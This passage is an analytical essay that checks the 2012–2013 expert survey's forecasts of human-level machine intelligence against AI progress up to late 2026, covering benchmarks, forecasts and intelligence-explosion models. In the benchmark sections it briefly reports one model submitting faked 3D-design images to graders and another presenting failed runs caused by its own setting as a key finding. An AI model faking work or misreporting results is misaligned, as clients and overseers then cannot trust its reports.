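| 1972 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2006 Dartmouth conference | Every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
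| 2009 AGI conference | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 Oxford conference | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–2013 survey | Most human professions | 2040 | About 27 |

The last three rows are dates for a 50% chance. Only the 2012–2013 survey comes close to 25 years, largely because of the AGI group. The most-cited authors' median date was 37 years away. Grace (2015) makes a similar point about the first row in *Michie and overoptimism*. The computer scientists of 1972 gave a longer wait than almost any group surveyed since, although early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. Their middle answer, 2022, is also the year by which the experts of 2012–2013 saw a 10% chance of HLMI.

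The idea of a constant horizon seems to come from collections of individual predictions rather than from surveys. People choose whether to publish a prediction, and those who expect AI soon have more reason to do so. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

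Another well-known argument for ignoring experts' dates rested on a spreadsheet error. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a dataset of predictions and concluded that those of AI experts were indistinguishable from those of other people. Grace (2016) traced this result to the error and Sotala (2016) confirmed it, in two posts both titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The correction removes that argument against surveying experts, but it doesn't show that their dates are accurate.

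## The forecast dates against AI progress from 2012 to 2026

The pooled median dates for HLMI in the 2012–2013 survey were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Only the first of these dates has passed, and no machine came close to doing most human professions by then. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 people still complained that such models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

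A 10% forecast is consistent with this outcome, but the outcome is only weak evidence for it, since a 1% forecast would have fitted about as well. The outcome is much stronger evidence against a confident forecast in 2012 that HLMI was ten years away. A 90% forecast implied only a 10% chance that HLMI would not arrive in that time.

The 10% dates of all four groups have also passed, ranging from 2020 for the Greek researchers to 2024 for the most-cited authors. Every group was forecasting the same event, so this doesn't count as four successes.

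The next real test will be of the earliest 50% dates. The median was 2040, so fewer than half of the respondents who named a year can have chosen one before 2030. Counting them would require the individual answers, which are no longer on the PT-AI website. Müller and Bostrom published a cumulative chart of the dates, but its axis covers three centuries, which is too coarse for a count.

### If non-arrival were the only news

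To work out what the survey implied for 2026, one has to fill in the years between the published dates. The simplest way is to draw a straight line. From 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040 is a rise of 40 percentage points in 18 years, or about 2.2 points a year. Four years after 2022, the forecast stands at

10 + 4 × (40 / 18) ≈ 18.9%

Now suppose that somebody held exactly this forecast, and has since learned only that HLMI had not arrived by 2026. The 18.9% that this person put on the years up to 2026 is gone, and the other 81.1% becomes the whole of the forecast. The new median is the year by which half of that remainder is used up, which is when the original forecast reaches

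18.9 + 81.1 / 2 ≈ 59.4%

The original forecast rises from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, or about 1.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, it reaches 59.4% a little over eight years after 2040, so the new median is 2048. The 10% date moves from 2022 to about 2030. The 90% date moves beyond 2075 and can't be calculated, because the survey has no data past that year.

This may help explain why advanced AI so often seems about 25 years away. A forecaster who keeps the same view and learns only that it has not yet arrived should keep moving the date back. In this example, a perfectly consistent forecaster expected to wait 27 years in 2013 and still expects to wait 22 years in 2026.

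The same calculation for each group gives these results:

| Group | Chance of HLMI by 2026 | Original 50% date | 50% date after non-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 15% | 2048 | 2054 |
| AGI conferences | 19% | 2040 | 2046 |
| Greek AI association | 18% | 2050 | 2060 |
| Most-cited authors | 13% | 2050 | 2053 |
| All | 19% | 2040 | 2048 |

The most-cited authors' forecast date moves least because they put little probability on the years before 2026 and a lot on the two decades after 2050.

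The main weakness of the method is that the three pooled dates may not belong to any one person. Suppose that three people had answered the survey as follows, and that B saw a 5% chance of HLMI by 2026:

| Respondent | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | 50% date after non-arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2015 | 2030 | 2050 | 2040 |
| B | 2030 | 2040 | 2075 | 2042 |
| C | 2022 | 2060 | 2100 | 2067 |
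| Median | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2042 |

The three medians match the real survey's, so the pooled calculation would again give 2048. But when each person updates separately, the group's median moves only to 2042, because B had expected almost nothing by 2026 and so B's estimate barely changes. The real shift might be smaller or larger than eight years, and we would need the individual answers to know. The straight line is also a guess, and the published medians leave out everyone who answered "never".

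The bigger problem is that the respondents would have had plenty of other evidence by 2026. Someone revisiting a 2013 answer then would also want to know how close machines had come to human-level intelligence.

### Professions done at a computer

The survey's definition did not exclude manual work, so a test limited to computer-based professions is more lenient. That test is still worth doing first because most progress since 2012 has been in software.

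Some of that progress goes far beyond what the definition required and beyond anything a typical mathematician ever achieves. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Patel describes how AI had already solved another of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

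But proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, which it can't do for the work in most professions. Developers can therefore let a model make many attempts and automatically reward the ones that work.

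Researchers have tried to measure professional work more directly. These are the best results on four tests:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Best result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single, well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer less than 5% of the time | July 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Realistic tasks from one research organisation | Met 65% of the requirements | October 2026 |
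| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 16.1% good enough for a paying client | July 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in fields such as product management | Completed everything in about 3% of tasks | July 2026 |

The four scores aren't on a common scale because the tests use different models, tasks and graders. Even so, the models did much better on single tasks than on anything resembling a whole job.

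GDPval, OpenAI's own test, uses tasks designed by people with at least 14 years of experience in professions from real estate to financial advice. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025 and nearly always by July 2026. However, human graders scored the first round and AI graders scored the later one.

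That change matters because AI graders can be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried them on the Remote Labor Index, which it had built with the company Scale AI. The graders overrated one OpenAI model's work by a factor of almost three, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In one project, the model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D design, which a grader could detect only by opening the design file and inspecting the geometry.

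The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, who took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself) succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice the score of the next-best model.

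Part of this rise came from a better set-up. A second AI acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. But the index may understate what AI can do in more ordinary office work, because many of the projects involve 3D modelling, animation, audio or graphic design.

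Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on 11 of its own employees' tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best of six models met 65% of the requirements, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

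Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none met the standard for employees. This standard may be higher than the 2013 definition's, since Epoch's researchers and designers are probably better at their jobs than a typical human in the same profession.

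AI progress can also be measured by the length of the tasks AI can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long its test tasks would take a human professional and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach tasks of a working year (50 times as long) in about 20 months.

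A model that can do a week-long task can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. Wiblin points out that METR's main tasks are clearly specified ones in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where AI is strongest. The human times come from people new to the code, and someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth as long. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a success rate of one half always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle third, but an employer would still need a person for the last. Faisal reports that no model reached the human standard on work that depends on judgement.

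The most realistic tests put AI in charge of a business. Andon Labs, a company that runs such tests, had an AI manage a café in Stockholm. According to Wiblin, it found an electricity supplier, hired two baristas and managed them through the messaging app Slack. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, which a typical café manager probably would not have done. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though many human owners fail too.

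Cost doesn't seem to be holding AI back. In an analysis Wiblin cites, AI's successes on METR's tasks cost about 3% of what a person would charge. A model could work about 30 times as long on a problem before it cost as much as a person, and the 2013 definition sets no limit on cost. But the extra thinking often brings only small improvements.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applies a standard close to the lenient reading, which is that AI should match most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. Mollick says AI "almost" meets this standard, but notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects AI to advance very fast but agrees that today's models can't simply take over white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn.

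On this reading, HLMI had not arrived by December 2026. AI can do many of the tasks in computer-based professions at least as well as a typical worker, but the tests don't show any model reliably doing a whole profession. Models are still weak at open-ended work, where someone has to decide what needs doing and notice when something has gone wrong.

### All professions, including manual ones

If manual professions count, AI is much further away, especially if "most professions" means the jobs most workers do. Farming alone employs about a quarter of the world's workers, and hundreds of millions more build, cook, clean, drive or care for others.

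A machine that did every desk job perfectly would therefore still fall far short of this standard. At the Stockholm café, for example, the AI could order coffee and arrange staff schedules, but it had to hire people to make the drinks.

There is less evidence on robots than on software, and it suggests that robotics is at an earlier stage of development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Plumbing and nursing involve a wide variety of such tasks, in places not arranged for robots, and mistakes can do serious damage.

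If AI takes over much of AI research, it may also speed up robotics research, so robots may improve faster than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was the other participant in the debate and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that many limitations of current systems would soon disappear once AI research was fully automated. Somebody would still have to design, build and test the robots' bodies. But the definition requires only that a machine can do the work, so a few working robots would be enough.

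### When forecasters now expect it

In late 2026, several people who follow AI closely gave dates or probabilities, each for a different level of ability:

| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | Match the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Outdo any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
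| Ege Erdil | Outdo any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Automate all work | 50% by 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | Overthrow a government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows development |

(The last forecast, by a leading AI safety researcher, comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.)

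An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far this could go with a fixed supply of computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in a loop that would fit ten years of progress into about six months.

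Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but shortened the estimate within about three months, partly because of the rapid progress in mathematics and evidence from the AI companies. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February.

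There are good reasons to doubt that faster work leads to equally fast progress. Wiblin recalls an AI researcher saying that some doctoral projects that took a year a decade ago would take an afternoon now. That is very roughly a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet AI has advanced at a fairly steady pace, because the problems got harder too. Companies also need chips to run experiments, and replacing staff with AI doesn't supply any. Wiblin thinks automated AI research is plausible by 2028, but sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s.

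Even Erdil's more cautious forecast implies much faster progress than the 2012–2013 survey's. The straight-line version of the survey forecast, updated for the fact that HLMI has not yet arrived, gives only about a 5% chance of HLMI in 2027 or 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI that outdoes every human expert in the same period, which is much harder than HLMI's standard of doing most jobs as well as a typical worker.

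These forecasters are not a representative sample. Patel interviewed the other three, and all four think about the subject constantly and know one another's arguments. Broader sources give later dates, though these have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait had fallen from about 50 years to about five, even on questions that require robotics.

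Surveys of larger groups differ widely. In February 2026, people working on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, though for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues warn that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training also reach very different conclusions from the same data.

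In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how soon AI changes society. A hospital, for example, might need years to change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes, even if a machine could already make the diagnoses.

This argument is about AI's effects, but the 2013 definition covers only ability. HLMI could exist for years while most people kept their jobs, so slow adoption would make a 2040 forecast harder to score without making it wrong. The clearest proof that a machine can carry out a profession is that employers rely on it. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work, which bears directly on the date. If they are right, rapid progress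 in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to when AI will be able to run a café.

### Whether 2040 looks early or late

For computer-based professions, 2040 looks late. AI already does many of their tasks, and its success on complete freelance projects rose more than sixfold in eight months. 2040 would be about right only if progress were much slower on open-ended work than on everything else. That could happen if training on problems with checkable answers does little for other abilities, or if chips become scarce. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030, after which it couldn't keep growing by taking chips from other uses.

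If manual professions count, 2040 looks about right, though it is perhaps more likely to be too late than too early. Erdil's median for automating all work is also 2040, and automating only most professions should be possible sooner. The February survey and the Metaculus questions also point to dates before 2040. But these forecasts depend on robots that don't yet exist, and the forecasters may share the optimism about AI that shaped the AGI group's answers in 2012.

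The 90% date of 2075 is harder to assess because few of the recent forecasts give a 90% date. Wiblin says the most cautious people in the AI industry expect superintelligence in 15 to 25 years, which would be 2051 at the latest. That makes 2075 look reasonable or even late, though someone whose median is 2051 could easily see more than a 10% chance of HLMI arriving after 2075.

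## Which methods the experts expected and how fast they thought AI would move past human level

The first question in the 2012–2013 survey was which research methods would lead to HLMI. After fourteen years of progress, the answer is fairly clear, at least for the AI that exists so far. How soon superintelligence would follow is still unknown.

### The approaches they ticked

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI and listed 17 options. Respondents could tick as many as they liked:

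| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of how minds work) | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (single systems that combine memory, reasoning and other faculties) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI that learns through having a body) | 34.9% |
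| Methods that nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% |
| Methods not on the list that somebody already knew of | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems (reasoning by explicit rules) | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
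| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. Someone who ticked cognitive science may well have ticked neural networks too, so ticking it wasn't a prediction that it would outperform them.

The order of the table also means less than it seems to. The percentages fit a total of 169 respondents, of whom 81 ticked cognitive science and 67 ticked neural networks. Neural networks missed joint second place by four ticks. (The figure for Bayesian nets is probably a misprint, since no whole number of people out of 169 makes 2.6%.)

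Some respondents may have misread the options. Thirty people ticked "no method will ever contribute", yet only two said HLMI would never become even 10% likely. Perhaps most of the thirty meant that no single method would be enough.

The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. In the AGI group, 46% selected it, but none of the most-cited authors did. The most-cited authors have been right so far, since none of today's leading AI systems came from copying a brain.

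### AlexNet and what followed

The first group received the questionnaire in November 2012, weeks after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards designed for video games. AlexNet was allowed five guesses at what each test photograph showed, and all five were wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

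A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, a computer adjusts the strengths slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the network's errors. The idea was decades old, but earlier researchers had lacked the data and computing power to train networks large enough for hard problems.

After AlexNet, researchers built much larger networks. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, a type of network that handles long texts well and runs efficiently on many chips at once. Companies trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then improved them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Training AlexNet took roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models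 took fewer than 10^26, which is about a hundred million times AlexNet's total.

Networks, data and hardware were therefore the right choices, and more than a third of respondents ticked each of them. If everyone had ticked nearly five boxes at random, each option would have got about 28%, so the group did somewhat better than chance. Few respondents chose logic-based systems, which have played a smaller part. But three-fifths left out neural networks, and more people chose cognitive science and integrated cognitive architectures than neural networks, though both have contributed much less. Neuroscience is harder to score, because the design of image-recognition networks goes back partly to research on the visual cortex of cats.

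The most-cited authors answered from May 2013, when AlexNet was already well known, but they didn't favor neural networks significantly more than the philosophers asked in November 2012. But only 29 of them answered, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Overlooking neural networks was a minor failure. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance", and they found no relevant link between the approaches respondents ticked and the dates they gave. The oversight doesn't seem to have made anyone expect HLMI later. The abilities that AI still lacks might also come from another approach on the list. For example, 4.1% for robotics looks very low given that the definition of HLMI includes manual professions, unless respondents thought "embodied systems" covered it.

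### The wait for superintelligence

The speed question asked for the chance of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. These are the medians, with a last column that draws a straight line between them to find when the probability reaches 50%:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Years until 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% | 24 |
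| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 15 |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 27 |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 30 |
| All | 10% | 75% | 19 |

According to Müller and Bostrom's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That describes the AGI group well, but the most-cited authors put the probability at 50% or less. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for the 30-year question. The mean was only 62% because a good number of respondents gave very low probabilities.

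AI Impacts asked AI researchers a nearly identical question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median probability of 10% within two years in all three surveys. The median probability within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. These estimates are close to those of the most-cited authors.

The definitions of both the starting point and the endpoint had changed. HLMI now meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is already most of the way to superintelligence and should shorten the wait. But the endpoint was now AI "vastly better" than humans in all professions, which should lengthen it. Nobody knows how far the two changes cancel out.

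Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but neither of these medians changed. ChatGPT's arrival apparently changed their minds about when AI would reach human level but not about what would happen next. It is also possible that few of them had thought hard about the question and that 10% was a convenient number for "unlikely".

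Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. That answer is consistent with a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years, but the two are in some tension, which suggests that respondents' views were less settled than the 10% figure alone implies.

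### Why the answers can't resolve yet

Neither period has begun, because HLMI has not arrived. When it does, people will probably argue about the date, and if they argue for two years, the shorter forecast will be almost impossible to score.

AI's abilities are also too uneven to fit the question's assumption that AI first reaches human level and then goes beyond it. If machines first matched the typical worker in 51% of professions when they already greatly surpassed every human in 40%, HLMI would have only just arrived. Yet machines would need to greatly surpass every human in only another 11% of professions to count as superintelligent.

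AI has already far surpassed people on some narrow tasks, though it still has weaknesses elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

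### How much AI research AI already does

People who expect AI to move quickly past human level usually expect an intelligence explosion, and AI already does some of the research that could start one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and used Claude both to investigate how staff did them and to rate how automated they were. An outside auditor might have rated them differently.

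Estimates of how much AI helps AI research get smaller as they get closer to measuring actual AI progress. According to Anthropic, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly written by Claude. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median guess among 130 of its research staff was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, which Anthropic also thinks was too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, written outside the company before it announced that model, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times.

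METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and their estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody outside can check the conclusion.

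A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason at length before answering. Its acceleration would then be a one-off gain that won't build on itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies started this kind of training. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page, argues that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. METR's report partly supports this explanation, since it says that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

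### Fast and slow readings

Experts still disagree about where this leads. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, records that some thought the pace of research could increase dramatically, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains a common way to model the question. Assume that the supply of chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research on better algorithms. The outcome then depends on

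r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

If r is 1.5, doubling the research input makes algorithms 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5, the same doubling makes algorithms only about 1.4 times as efficient, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The threshold for an intelligence explosion is therefore r = 1.

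One objection is that companies overestimate r because many algorithms work better with more computing power, which has grown quickly but would hardly grow at all during an explosion. Davidson thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, a company triples its computing power in a year and calculates that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. If it had tested both with the previous year's computing power, the new ones would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

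That correction may matter more than Davidson suggests. The model uses logarithmic growth rates, and ln 2.5 is about 24% smaller than ln 3.3. An r of 1.2 would therefore fall to about 0.9, and progress would slow instead of accelerating explosively. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the real figure.

Anthropic leans towards the view that AI will move past human level quickly. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks progress may accelerate further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, but still considers computing power important for AI development.

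People could be another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. Anthropic says humans are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. To test this, it took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for the next step. A second Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This shows improvement, but the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly.

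Companies might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each lab set limits on capability and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures for this, and argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Respondents to the 2012–2013 survey were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed when they answered the question about dates, but not the one about speed, so a deliberate pause would count against the higher forecasts of speed.

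The median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI now looks too low. AI already does a large share of AI research, and by the time it can do most professions, it will probably be far ahead of people in many of them. That is especially likely if manual professions count, because the two years would then start later, after software had improved further while robots caught up. But superintelligence in most professions might also require robots that outdo every human plumber and nurse, which could take more than two years to develop.

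Even a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI seems cautious. It would take longer only if progress stalled or if governments and companies held it back for decades. Anthropic says progress could stall if more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely, though an AI company has an obvious interest in thinking so. Without a stall or a deliberate delay, the most-cited authors' estimate of 50% is hard to justify.

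## Researcher surveys from 2016 to 2023 and how their forecasts fared

Most respondents to the 2012–2013 survey had attended an event that the survey's organisers helped to run. Since 2016, other teams have put similar questions to much larger groups of published AI researchers. Until 2022, those groups expected HLMI around 2060, twenty years later than the pooled date in the 2012–2013 survey. They also gave dates for narrower achievements, from playing Atari games to folding laundry, and some of those forecasts have resolved.

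### The surveys and their dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited 1,634 researchers to take a survey. All had published in 2015 at NeurIPS (then NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey with few changes in 2022 and 2023. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*.

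| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate | HLMI 50% likely by | Full automation 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 2018 authors at the same two | 524 | 20% | 2060 | not reported |
| 2022 | Half of the 2021 authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

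Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues gives the 2016 survey's forecast for this as 2136 in its text but 2138 in a table. The original report put full automation 122 years away, which matches 2138.

Each forecast rests on fewer answers than the survey's total number of respondents. AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the questionnaire short, so the 2016 dates rest on 259 answers about HLMI and 97 about full automation. The 2023 survey had 1,714 and 774 usable answers, respectively. Zhang and colleagues dropped 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions and a few whose answers made no sense, which left 296, or 11% of those invited.

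The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. A change in who took part doesn't explain this, because the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same dates as everyone else. But the dates for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views about HLMI much more than their views about the steps towards it.

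Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance. If it was real, these researchers lengthened their timelines a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by early 2026. That January, the newest post on its blog was a methodology Q&A from October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

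### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts turned each set of three into a smooth curve showing the probability that HLMI will exist by any given year. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero today and can have a long tail. Two numbers determine its shape, and AI Impacts used a computer to find the values that bring the curve closest to the three points.

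The next step is to average the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist by year t, the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom did something simpler. They took everyone's 50% dates and reported the middle one.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data with other methods. The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, but a curve with two parameters generally can't pass through all three, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points made hardly any difference to the group's result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

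Replacing the mean with the median mattered more. Here is an invented group of five:

| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0% | 15% |
| Respondent B | 0% | 90% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 95% |
| Respondent D | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent E | 85% | 100% |
| Mean | 20% | 80% |
| Median | 5% | 95% |

One enthusiast raises the mean for 2040, and one sceptic lowers it for 2100. The real data have the same pattern. A mean therefore makes the group look less certain than its typical member, because it puts more probability on both very early and very late dates.

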